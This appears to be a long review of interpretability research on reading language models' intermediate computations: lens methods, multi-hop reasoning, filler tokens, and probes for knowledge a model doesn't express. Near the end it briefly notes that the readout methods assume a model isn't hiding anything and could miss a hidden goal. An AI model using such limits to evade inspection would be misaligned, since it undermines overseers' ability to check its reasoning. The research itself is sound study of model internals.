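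The reviewer is still cautious about concluding that the model works in English. The vectors for a word and its translation are probably similar, so either word may score well when the concept is present. If English words also have slightly longer vectors in the unembedding matrix, their scores will vary more and they will take more of the top places. This worry is more serious for the earlier studies because the logit lens is known to be biased towards certain words.

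The Qwen replication reproduced the multilingual result, both when reading the states and when changing them. It also found evidence that the tokens read from the middle layers aren't always English. On ambiguous English sentences, such as puns and lines of poetry, the J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B listed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence". Pushing the states away from these tokens made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. The reviewer chose the prompts by hand and calls the finding preliminary. The language that appears in the middle layers may depend on the model's training data and on which concepts have their own token.

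### Do harder problems take more layers?

A model that solves problems step by step might need more layers for longer problems. Curth and colleagues tested this with their family puzzles, which are very short stories. In one, Michael has a son, John, whose sister is Elizabeth. The story ends with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", and the model should add "daughter". Each story required the model to combine between two and ten relationships, with 100 stories for each length, and every answer was a single token. They tested open models with 120 million to 14 billion parameters. They used the logit lens rather than the tuned lens because they wanted to know how close a state already was to an answer, not what later layers would turn it into.

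In every model, family words became readable about two-thirds of the way through the layers. In some of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier on easy stories than on hard ones. In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for stories of all lengths, and these models did poorly throughout. The researchers describe this as limited evidence that models adapt their use of depth. The evidence may be weaker than that, because a curve that ends at a low accuracy can seem to start late when it only has a small first rise.

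Activation patching gave somewhat different results. The researchers changed one relationship in a story, then patched in single states from the original version. In longer stories, information about the changed word generally began to spread to later positions at an earlier layer. So the models started combining information sooner when there was more to combine, even where the logit lens showed no difference.

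The evidence was clearer after Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models further on the task, in two ways. When they adjusted every weight, accuracy on longer stories rose later in the network, as the step-by-step account predicts. When they adjusted only the attention weights, with a method that preserves the model's general abilities, the logit lens showed little difference between easy and hard stories. Patching indicated that both versions used more layers for longer stories. But the models with every weight adjusted lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in training, so their results may not apply to ordinary models.

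Earlier studies by Csordás and colleagues (2025) and by Yi Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) found no such adaptation. Curth and colleagues suggest that these studies missed it because they defined difficulty loosely and averaged over many answer tokens. Comparing depths between models can also mislead. In Curth and colleagues' results, family words became readable earliest in Phi-4 and latest in the Qwen2.5 models, though the models have similar designs. This order may depend more on how closely each model's middle layers match its output format than on when it finds the answer.

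### Concepts without a token

All three lenses can list only tokens from the model's vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues note that "prompt injection", the name for hostile instructions hidden in a text, appears in the J-lens as two entries that the reader has to combine. The reviewer points out that many models split numbers into digits, so an intermediate result of twenty-two may have no token of its own. An abstract idea might be spread over dozens of loosely related words. Gurnee and colleagues have developed versions for longer phrases but think these could be improved.

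The J-lens also returns words without grammar. If it returns "spider", "legs" and "eight", we can't tell whether the model has linked the eight to the legs or the legs to the spider. The Chinese tokens in Qwen suggest that what a lens can show can depend heavily on the model's vocabulary. The reviewer suspects that English-language models represent the same kind of question about meaning but have no single token for it that a lens could show.

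### What the average leaves out

Ostrow and colleagues worked out which directions in a hidden state the averaging favours. An average of many Jacobians need not resemble any one of them, and in four open models they found that it differed visibly from the individual matrices. They write the strength with which the J-lens responds to a direction v as a product:

‖J · v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

Here a(v) is the average size of the direction's effect on the final states, ρ_τ is the share of that effect that remains after averaging over later token positions, and ρ_c is the share that remains after averaging over contexts. Suppose one direction raises a word's score by 2 in one context and lowers it by 2 in another, while a second direction raises a different word's score by 1 in both. The first direction has the larger effect in each context, but its effects average to zero, so the J-lens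 detects only the second.

The J-lens should therefore favour information that changes slowly, such as the topic of a document, over information that changes with every word, such as part of speech. It should also favour concepts that the model handles the same way in every context. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of a prompt announcing that today is opposite day, which changes the meaning of every later statement. The J-lens could miss an intermediate step whose effect depends on such a rule, even if that step is important to the answer.

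They checked the theory by training small two-layer transformers on artificial sequences with three hidden quantities whose steadiness they could control. The J-lens ranked these quantities in the predicted order in nearly every run, though the results for context were noisier. They haven't tested these predictions on the intermediate steps of a large language model.

Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs contributes most of the average. Some of these pairs link a position to its own output, while others involve a few positions that influence, or are influenced by, many others. They rebuilt the lens for Qwen3-8B from only the strongest fifth of pairs and counted the places, across layers and positions, where an expected intermediate concept was among the top ten tokens. Averaged over six tasks, this count rose from 18.7 to 22.1. The count did not rise for two-step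 factual questions (16.6 against 16.4), and keeping only the strongest 1% of pairs lowered the overall average to 16.5. They describe the work as still in progress.

### How much the newest lens adds

The J-lens improves on the logit lens, but the advantage is easy to overstate. Gurnee and colleagues found that the two agree closely in the last several layers, and they write that the logit lens captures much of the same structure, though less reliably, especially in earlier layers. According to the reviewer, their tests show that a J-lens built only from effects on a single output position does just slightly better than the logit lens, so most of the measured gain comes from including later positions. This makes sense when a model retrieves a fact well before it needs to output it. For example, when processing "Michael Jordan", it may retrieve "basketball" although the next word is likely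 to be something else.

Yan and colleagues' results complicate this account. Their lens built only from effects on the same position kept most of the readable intermediate concepts, an average of 17.1 compared with 18.7 for the full version. But they left the logit lens out of that comparison and counted appearances in the top ten, so the two sets of results don't directly conflict.

*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes a small reproduction that anyone can repeat. It uses Gemma-3-4b, an open model with 34 layers, and the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" became visible only after layer 26, and "eight" appeared at layer 29. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and was the top word in layers 22 to 24, before "legs" and "claws" replaced it. The J-lens showed the unspoken animal about five layers earlier,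 but both lenses showed it, and this is one prompt chosen to illustrate the method.

A wider problem with lenses is that readers can pick out the words they expect. Someone who already knows that the answer involves a spider will notice "spider" in a table of several hundred words and pass over the rest. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that some readouts make no sense to them and that they haven't systematically measured how often this happens. The reviewer expects many false positives and would use the J-lens to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them.

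The number of prompts needed to build the lens is less of an obstacle. The reviewer reports that ten prompts of 128 tokens give a lens almost as good as one built from a thousand, and used 25 for the Qwen replication. On newly made test sets, that replication succeeded for multilingual prompts and for recognising misspelt words, but failed for poetry, as it had for arithmetic. The scores for loosely associated concepts looked poor, which the reviewer attributes to a test that accepted only one answer.

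On two-step factual questions in Qwen, changing the intermediate concept seemed to have a weak but real effect, but the researchers then found that changing the answer directly always worked better. The reviewer suspects that the questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors may differ mainly by a general "capital city" direction. If so, a lens could list "France" because the state already points towards "Paris", even if the model never used France as a step.

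## Checking readouts on tasks with known intermediate steps

Researchers can ask questions whose intermediate value they already know and decide in advance what counts as a hit, so that they don't pick out only the words they expect from a lens's output. For example, if a question asks how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the readout scores a hit if it ranks "spider" near the top. Researchers can then calculate the hit rate over several hundred questions and compare it with how often the same readout lists "spider" for questions about other animals.

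Knowing the intermediate value also makes it easier to tell whether the model computed it. Researchers can choose a value that doesn't appear in the prompt and check whether it becomes readable before the answer does.

### Two-step factual questions

The prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" combines two facts. The model has to identify the singer, Stevie Wonder, and then recall his mother. Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity, meaning the item that connects the two facts, and a correct answer doesn't mention him.

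Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, summarise two early studies of such questions. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) found that language models identify the bridge entity internally, but found weaker evidence that the models go on to complete the second step. Biran and colleagues (2024) located the bridge entity in early layers and the second step in later ones. They suspected that models sometimes fail because they identify the bridge entity only after the layers that could look up the second fact have run. To test this, they patched a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier layer of the same question, which gave the model another chance to process it. This repaired up to 66% of the wrong answers, counting a question as repaired if any of the patches they tried worked.

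These results are consistent with each step taking place a few layers above the previous one, and with the rule that results only move upward through the layers within one pass.

### Models trained on invented facts

It is hard to know which facts a commercial or open model saw during training, and in what combinations. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, avoided this problem by training small eight-layer transformers from scratch on 40,000 invented facts. Each fact linked one made-up entity to another through a relation. The models saw every fact on its own, and they also saw many two-step combinations of facts drawn from 95% of the total. The remaining 5% never appeared in combination.

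| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on new two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| also seen in combinations | also seen in combinations | perfect after long training |
| seen only alone | also seen in combinations | improved later, but only partly |
| also seen in combinations | seen only alone | near chance |
| seen only alone | seen only alone | near chance |

The models had learned all the facts, so missing knowledge can't explain the failures. Zhang and colleagues used the logit lens and found that by layer 5 the bridge entity had a high probability at the position of the first relation. Above that layer, the final answer became more probable at the position of the second relation. They then replaced the layer-5 state with a state from a different fact that led to the same bridge entity. During training, the model became more likely to answer correctly after this replacement, and its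 accuracy on new combinations rose at about the same time. Replacing the layer-5 state with random noise made the answers worse, so the model was using that state.

Zhang and colleagues think the second step fails because of how the model learned the facts. When the model learns a fact in isolation, its lower layers retrieve the answer and its upper layers only have to convert that answer into output. In a two-step question, the upper layers must use the bridge entity to look up the second fact themselves. They learn to do this only for facts that appeared second in a training combination. This explanation is supported by the finding that a linear map could predict the final state from the layer-5 state almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-step questions.

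Zhang and colleagues ran a better test by changing the architecture. They made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so the same weights processed the question twice. They then tested combinations of two facts in which the second fact had appeared in training only on its own. Accuracy rose from near chance to 97% when the first fact had appeared in other combinations during training, and to 84% when neither fact had. On questions in ordinary language, the figures were 79% and 66%. So the standard models had formed a readable bridge entity and stored the second fact, but their upper layers couldn't connect the two. Finding the bridge entity with a lens would not have shown that the model could answer the question.

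### Answers that appear before the middle step

The orderly pattern holds less well on longer questions. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two older open models, GPT-J-6B and Llama3-8B, on questions with two to four steps. They used Patchscopes, a readout that inserts a hidden state into a different prompt and has the model continue the text. Their prompt listed a few names with short descriptions ("Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East") and ended with a placeholder, which they replaced with the state they wanted to read. If the model then described a particular singer, they counted that singer as readable from that state.

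They kept only questions that the model answered correctly and whose individual facts it could also recall. For Llama3-8B, they compared the first layer where the final answer was readable with the first layer where the first bridge entity was readable.

| Steps in the question | Questions where both were readable | Final answer readable first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37% |
| 3 | 185 | 46% |
| 4 | 116 | 70% |

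On four-step questions, the final answer became readable at the last token around layer 4 on average, while the first bridge entity became readable at the subject's name between layers 5 and 6. The model probably had not completed four lookups in four layers. Liu and colleagues propose that early layers retrieve several likely entities at once, including the answer, based on the words processed so far, and that later attention layers then select among them.

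The early readings may partly be noise. Liu and colleagues note that Patchscopes can produce random text from early layers, often mentioning common entities such as countries, which may happen to match the answer. Measuring the *first* appearance makes this problem worse, because one chance match is enough. When they discarded the 90% of outputs least similar to the questions, the final answer still came first on average for four-step questions, but by less than one layer (5.8 against 5.9 with one filter and 5.1 against 5.9 with another). In GPT-J, the final answer came later on average for these questions (layer 9.5 against 5.4).

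Liu and colleagues also tested which positions affected the answer. They added noise to the subject's name, recorded the damaged states, and copied them one at a time into a normal run. In GPT-J, damaging early layers at the last few tokens lowered the probability of the right answer more than damaging the subject's position did, but in Llama3-8B it had a much smaller effect than damaging the subject's position. So the early answer seems to have had less influence in the model where it appeared earliest. This weakens the case that Llama3-8B relies on a quick guess, but it doesn't restore the step-by-step account.

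The dispute also affects how to interpret Biran and colleagues' repair, which they took as evidence that the bridge entity had appeared too late. Liu and colleagues suggest that moving a late state to an earlier layer strengthens the early recall of the answer. A late state may contain both the bridge entity and the beginnings of the answer, so the patch alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Replacing only the bridge entity, and leaving the rest of the state unchanged, is a more specific test.

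### Shortcuts around the middle step

A model can answer some two-step questions without taking the middle step. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) give the example of a sentence about where the Summer Olympics were held in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The sentence stops after "the country of", and the model has to complete it. The intended middle step is her birth year, 1984. But her name often appears near "United States" in text, so a model could give the right answer by association. It could also ignore her name and give a country that often follows "the country of".

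A readable bridge entity doesn't rule out that the model reached its answer by association. Johansson's name may activate a representation of her birth year in any sentence that mentions her, whether or not the question needs it. A lens could then find 1984 even if the model didn't use it to reach "United States". One way to check would be to run the same readout on questions about Johansson that don't involve her birth year.

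Yang and colleagues estimated that 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset allowed shortcuts. They built SOCRATES, a set of 7,232 questions whose starting entity and answer did not appear together in any of about 4.8 billion documents. They also dropped questions that a model could answer without the starting entity. They then measured how often 41 language models answered correctly without writing the bridge entity, counting only questions for which the model knew both facts.

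The best models of 2024 correctly answered more than 80% of questions whose bridge entity was a country, but about 6% of those whose bridge entity was a year. When the models could write out their reasoning, they did much better, and their accuracy varied less between types of question. The bridge entity was also readable more often in the types of question that models answered well, as expected if the models were using it.

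Filtering removed far more questions of some types than of others. The paper counts 6,975 questions that have a year as the intermediate step and only 166 that have a country, so the 80% comes from a small group. Still, the contrast is large, and it makes a general statement such as "language models can reason in two steps internally" hard to defend. Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggests a possible reason for the contrast. Training data may combine facts about countries in many ways, but mostly present the winner of a prize in a given year as a fact on its own.

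### Why dots can help

In two-step questions, the model has to find the intermediate value while processing the question itself. Adding filler tokens, which are meaningless tokens such as a row of dots between the question and the answer, gives the model more positions at which to compute. A reader can't learn from these tokens how the model reached its answer, so they provide a hard test of whether its steps can be read from its internal states.

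Each dot adds a position that the model can use for a separate lookup, and the answer's position can then collect the results. Because the dots don't add layers, they let the model do more work in parallel but not more steps in sequence.

Early tests suggested that existing models couldn't take advantage of this. Lanham and colleagues (2023) replaced a model's written reasoning with dots and found no benefit. Pfau and colleagues (2024) showed that small transformers could learn to use dots, but only with specially designed training. Greenblatt (2025 and 2026) then found that recent commercial models benefited without such training. With 300 counting tokens, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-step factual questions rose from 18% to 34%.

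Brauer and colleagues extended this to two open models whose hidden states they could examine, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (1 trillion). They told the models to answer at once, without reasoning in words, and gave them five worked examples in the same format. The table shows accuracy without filler and with the most helpful filler reported.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
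|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | the age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Sum of two facts | atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21.1% → 24.1% | 27.3% → 35.6% |
| Letter of a name | last letter of the capital of Haryana, in India | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Equations | ab = 51; da = 2ab − 21; what is 3da − 79? | 31.1% → 61.0% | 18.4% → 36.4% |

Kimi K2 received an easier version of the equations, so its scores in the last row aren't comparable with DeepSeek's. The gains also varied widely across tasks and models. DeepSeek V3's accuracy nearly doubled on equations but hardly changed on sums of two facts, where counting tokens turned about 9% of its answers from wrong to right but turned others from right to wrong. Qwen 3 480B, another large open model, improved slightly on letters and not at all on addition.

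Dots, numbers in order and letters in order helped about equally, while scrambled sequences did about ten points worse on the single-fact sums. Filler placed before the question gave no benefit, which makes sense because those tokens can't hold information about the question.

A model can also give better answers when it writes the filler itself. Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to write out its reasoning, wrote its own filler when asked and followed the required format in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on equations was 28.7% without filler, 39.2% after writing 25 dots and 45.8% after counting to 25.

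### What the dots contain

Brauer and colleagues first read the filler positions with the logit lens, looking only at how it ranked numbers. For sums of two facts in DeepSeek V3, the first atomic number was most readable near the start of the filler and the second later. In correct answers, the sum appeared in the last layers at the position where the answer begins. At the best layer and position for each, the lens ranked the first atomic number highest in 79% of correct answers, the second in 58%, and the sum in 88%. A J-lens worked best at the same layers and positions, with almost identical accuracy.

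To find those positions, the researchers had to know the values. They also built a procedure for someone who doesn't. It reads every filler position in the upper half of the layers and gives each token v in the vocabulary a score:

score(v) = Σ over layers ℓ and positions t of [p(v | ℓ, t) − average of p(v | ℓ, t) over all questions]

Here p is the logit lens's probability for the token on the question being studied. Subtracting the average removes tokens that score highly on every question, such as formatting tokens. The procedure keeps the 50 tokens with the highest totals and passes them to another language model, the judge, which guesses what values the first model was using without being shown the question or the answer.

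In one example, the list included the Chinese word for boron, "Neptune", "93", "5", "Np" and "Californ". Boron is element 5 and neptunium (Np) is element 93, and these numbers add up to 98, the atomic number of californium. "Californ" may therefore reflect the sum, but the list also included "uranium", which is merely next to neptunium in the periodic table.

The table shows how often the procedure recovered the intermediate value (or both values, for sums of two facts) on questions the model had answered correctly. "Top two" means the value was among the two highest-scoring numbers or words, with no judge used.

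| Task and model | Top two | With Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number, DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 89.3% | 94.3% |
| Sum of two facts, DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 51.1% | 82.3% |
| Sum of two facts, Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 75.7% | 90.0% |
| Letter of a name, DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 85.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter of a name, Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 83.9% | 90.2% |
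| Equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% | 82.6% |

A capable judge, like a powerful probe, might work out the values itself. When Brauer and colleagues gave the judge a list from a different question, it was right about 1% of the time, so it wasn't just guessing what such questions usually contain. When they removed all but the numbers from the lists for sums of two facts, Sonnet's accuracy fell to 36.4% for DeepSeek V3 and 73.1% for Kimi K2, almost the same as without a judge. When they kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, it fell to 39.2% and 28.2%.

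The last test shows that the judge sometimes generates values itself, although the researchers conclude that it only selects them from the list. After the researchers removed both atomic numbers, Sonnet still named them in more than a quarter of cases, presumably because it saw "neptunium" and knew the number. The original question named the elements, so a name on the list might only be a copy. For sums of two facts, then, the figures of 82% and 90% measure what a well-informed reader can work out from the states, which may be more than the model had computed.

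The equations give cleaner evidence. Their variables have nonsense names, so the judge can't look anything up and adds almost nothing. In the example in the table of tasks, the model has to go from 51 to 102, then 81, then 243, then 164, and only 51 appears in the prompt. Across all the equations, the middle variable (here 81) was among the readout's top five numbers 95% of the time, and the starting value only 22% of the time. If the readout had mainly been picking up numbers copied from the prompt, the starting value should have scored best.

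With 25 dots, these values appeared in the same order through the layers as they did without filler, but across many positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning in words, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The researchers present this as a visual comparison on one task, but it is consistent with the idea that dots give the model more room for its usual calculation rather than replacing written steps.

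### Transplanting the filler

Brauer and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on what the dots contain by moving that content from one question to another. During a run, a model's key-value cache stores the vectors that later positions will read through attention. The researchers replaced the stored vectors at the filler positions, in every layer, with those from a second question, the donor. They kept everything else the same, including the original question.

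For questions asking for one fact plus a number, the test used 500 pairs with the same number but different facts. With 100 dots, the donor question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's possible next tokens. For equations, it rose from 236th to 15th. The dots therefore carry question-specific information that affects the answer.

But the model switched to the donor's answer in only 13% of the pairs with one fact and 6.4% of the pairs of equations. The transplant changed the model's answer in 34.7% of the equations, though usually to something other than the donor's. This may be because the model can still attend to the original question when it answers, and the question conflicts with the transplanted filler. The result supports the claim that the model uses the filler, but it doesn't show that the filler alone determines the answer.

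A finer test on sums of two facts supports the readout. The first atomic number was readable with the logit lens at 12 of 53 filler positions. Transplanting only those 12 produced 93% of the rise in rank that came from transplanting all 53, and the other 41 had little effect. The value therefore mattered here at the positions where it was readable. In Sharma and colleagues' bracket experiment, by contrast, nesting depth was readable, but removing it from the residual stream did no harm. Even so, transplanting all 53 positions produced the donor's answer only 7.4% of the time.

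### Wrong answers with the right ingredients

If a model gives the wrong sum for the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the output doesn't show whether it used a wrong atomic number or added incorrectly. The hidden states can help distinguish these errors. Brauer and colleagues compared correct and wrong answers with ten filler dots and did not use a judge.

| Sum of two facts | Both numbers in the top two | Their sum in the top two |
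|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, correct | 34.0% | 21.7% |
| DeepSeek V3, wrong | 55.4% | 2.0% |
| Kimi K2, correct | 72.4% | 11.2% |
| Kimi K2, wrong | 81.8% | 0.7% |

In most of the wrong answers, both models had retrieved the two atomic numbers, but the sum was almost never readable. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the models retrieved the facts but failed to combine them, which nobody could tell from the final answer.

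The first part of the diagnosis is stronger than the second. The correct sum is the correct answer, so we would expect it to be missing when a model answers wrongly. The readings don't show whether the model failed to add or added and got a wrong total. A readable sum also takes one of the top two places, so both atomic numbers can't be there too. The readings therefore don't show that the models remembered the facts better when they answered wrongly.

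On questions about capitals, by contrast, the name of the city was readable less often when the model answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly (48% versus 58% in DeepSeek V3, and 42% versus 58% in Kimi K2). Some of those mistakes therefore seem to begin with the model failing to retrieve the city. The same readout can point to different faults in different tasks, which makes it more useful than a general measure of the model's confidence.

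### Four ways for a program to turn out

In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make this kind of diagnosis more systematic. They gave language models short Python programs and asked for the result, which was always a single digit. At each layer, they tested whether a linear probe could identify the correct digit from the hidden state at the last position of the prompt. They also tested whether the model's remaining layers could produce the digit after they moved that state into a prompt that contained the question but no program.

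The second test is closer to what the model itself can do with the state, but in a normal run the later layers can also attend to the program. A state that fails the test might therefore be adequate when the program is available.

Chen and colleagues use "brewing" to mean the stretch from the probe's first success to the first layer where both tests succeed. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model trained for programming, brewing lasted 10.7 layers on average, or 38% of the model's depth. Across 16 models, it ranged from 24% to 42%. Under this definition, brewing can't have a negative length even when the second test succeeds before the probe, as it did in about a quarter of the programs. Either test may also be right by luck at some layer, since there are only ten possible digits, but the main findings held when the researchers required success at two or three layers in a row.

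They sorted the runs in which the probe found the answer into four outcomes:

| Outcome | Do both tests succeed at the same layer? | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | yes | the model gives the correct answer |
| Overprocessed | yes | the model gives a wrong answer |
| Misresolved | no | the second test settles on one wrong digit in the last layers |
| Unresolved | no | the second test settles on no digit |

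Two kinds of program show why the distinction is useful, since accuracy fell sharply in both but for different reasons. When the number of arithmetic steps rose from two to four, the share of resolved runs fell from 42.6% to 12.6%, and overprocessed runs, in which the model had a usable answer and then lost it, rose from 25.4% to 47.5%. When one function called another and the depth of these calls rose from one to three, resolved runs fell from 61.1% to 2.5%, and unresolved runs, in which the model never reached a usable answer, rose from 19.1% to 57.4%.

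Interventions gave these labels some support, though many runs stayed wrong. For overprocessed runs, Chen and colleagues took the state from the first layer where both tests had succeeded and blended it back in at a later layer. This corrected 47.8% of the runs on average at the nearest later layer they tried. For unresolved runs, they took the state from the first layer where the probe had succeeded and inserted it near the output, which corrected 22% to 38%, depending on the task. The same insertion left 84% to 100% of resolved runs correct. They had to know the right answer to choose these states, so the method can explain mistakes after the fact but can't prevent them.

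The framework also helped explain why models often do worse on a program that writes out each repetition on its own line than on an equivalent program that uses a loop. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe found the answer at about the same depth for both, but the written-out version was less likely to reach the point where both tests succeeded. For programs that updated two variables, the researchers copied the outputs of two late MLPs from the model's run on the loop version into its run on the written-out version. This closed 82.6% of the gap in the correct digit's score but corrected only 13 of 70 wrong answers. Copying MLP output from an unrelated program closed 29.5% of the gap and corrected none.

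### Models that reason in vectors

CODI, a method by Shen and colleagues (2025), trains a model to replace its written reasoning with a short series of hidden vectors. Each vector goes back into the bottom of the network as the next input, in place of a token. This removes the bottleneck that affects both filler and ordinary text, because a result from a high layer can return to the lowest one without first becoming a single token. The model therefore gains extra steps as well as extra space.

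Nobody can read such vectors directly, so Shen and colleagues projected them onto the model's vocabulary, much as a logit lens would. On arithmetic word problems, the top tokens often included the intermediate results that a written solution would contain. This shows what the vectors hold, but not whether later steps depend on those results. Training may also help explain the match, since CODI learns from written solutions to the same kind of problem. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) come closer to showing dependence. According to Brauer and colleagues, Zhu's team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on artificial tasks and found that it relied on the intermediate values in its written reasoning, and that trained hidden tokens could store such values too.

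### Work without a list of steps

All these experiments start from a list of correct steps. No such list exists for drafting a contract, planning a research project or looking for a fault in a large program. Each of these tasks may have dozens of reasonable routes, and no one can say in advance which word should appear at layer 40. A judge could still turn 50 tokens into a plausible account of what the model was doing, but no one could score that account against known steps.

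Even when a task's expected intermediate steps are known, the model may not follow them. If a bridge entity is missing from the readout, the readout could have failed, the model could have taken a shortcut, or it could have recalled the answer in some less orderly way, as Liu and colleagues suggest. On arithmetic, researchers can narrow down the explanation by changing the numbers and repeating the test many times. This is much harder for a task such as analyzing a contract, because they would need many versions of the contract that change only one intermediate step in the model's reasoning.

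Brauer and colleagues limit their claims to tasks whose steps can each be expressed as a single number or name, and to models that aren't trying to hide anything. They expect goals and intentions to be harder to read, because there may be no single token that represents them. Their procedure would also tend to remove evidence of a hidden goal that a model pursued in every question, because it subtracts whatever is common to all of them.

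## Trained probes for answers the model does not give

A question such as "What is the capital of Connecticut?" may have no intermediate value to look for in the hidden states, so researchers have trained probes to tell correct answers from wrong ones. When the probe favours the correct answer and the model outputs a wrong one, several papers conclude that the model knew the answer but did not give it. That conclusion requires ruling out simpler explanations. The output probabilities may already favour the correct answer, the probe may have learned the task from its labelled examples, or it may only detect which questions are hard.

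### Which token the probe reads

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) gave questions from ten datasets to four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and let them answer freely. They labelled each response right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer, then trained a linear probe to predict the label from the hidden state at one layer and one token position.

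Earlier studies had usually probed the last token of the prompt or of the response. Orgad and colleagues also probed the exact answer tokens, the ones that would change whether the response is correct if they were replaced. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the exact answer is "Hartford". The table gives the AUC, the chance that a random correct response scores higher than a random wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. P(True) is the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether its answer is correct.

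| Score | Mistral 7B, trivia | Mistral 7B, maths | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| P(True), exact answer | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

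The probe's position matters a lot, at least in Mistral, where moving it from the last token to the exact answer raised the AUC on trivia from 0.71 to 0.85. The position also limits what the result means, because at "Hartford" the model has already produced its answer and is processing it as input. The probe therefore judges an existing answer, which is easier than finding one, and its accuracy doesn't show that the model had a better alternative available. The probe did much worse at the end of the question, before the answer.

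The probe's advantage over the model's output also varies. The lowest logit in the answer, which needs no training, scored within 0.04 of the probe for Llama 3 on trivia but 0.21 below it for Mistral on maths.

A probe that detects truth in general should work on new kinds of question. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. Most scored above 0.5, but the measure also counted a probe as successful if it reliably rated wrong answers higher. The probes rarely beat the score obtained from the logits, and the exceptions were mostly between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts.

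The kinds of error the probes could recognise suggest that they partly measured the model's confidence. Orgad and colleagues drew 30 answers to each trivia question and trained further probes to predict the pattern of answers. These probes were good at recognising questions on which the model gave more than ten different answers (AUC 0.84 to 0.90), but much worse at recognising questions on which it kept repeating the same wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67). A user would most want a warning about these repeated errors, because repeated sampling doesn't reveal them.

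### Ranking answers to the same question

A probe can reject a wrong answer because the model was unsure, even if nothing in the model favours the right one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, avoided this problem by comparing answers to the same question, which also removes differences in difficulty between questions. They define a model's knowledge of a fact relative to a method of scoring answers:

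K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer

By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge if some score based on its internal states gives a clearly higher average K than every score based on its output probabilities.

They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they drew 1,000 answers and added the reference answer if it hadn't appeared. Another language model marked the answers. The internal score came from a linear probe on the hidden state after the question and a candidate answer. One of the questions was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. These are the scores from Gemma 2 9B:

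| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranks every pair correctly, although it scores "Volvo" only slightly above "BMW Group" and rates all six answers as more likely wrong than right. It can't have learned this fact from its labels, because its training questions were about other facts, but it could have learned a general rule. Both correct answers repeat a word from the question, and a probe trained partly on manufacturers might have learned that such answers are more likely to be correct.

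Across all the questions, the probe's K averaged 40% higher than that of the best output-based score. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. P(True) was the best output-based score in every comparison and did especially well in Llama. So Llama could often identify a correct answer when asked about it directly, even when it was unlikely to write it unprompted.

For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 answers was correct. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. That share falls to 7.2% if we count only the cases where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1%. In those cases, the probe can't simply have been copying the model's probabilities. Some of the cases will be due to luck, especially where the model produced few different wrong answers.

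The practical gain was small. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly. Choosing the most probable of the sampled answers raised this to 22.3%, and choosing the answer the probe scored highest raised it to 23.7%. In Gemma, which had the largest gap in K, the probe added one percentage point. Average accuracy reached 32.0% only when Gekhman and colleagues added the reference answer to the candidates, which isn't possible in practice. Their result is good evidence that the models store some facts they rarely express, but it isn't evidence of an intermediate computation, because recognising who makes a bus doesn't require one.

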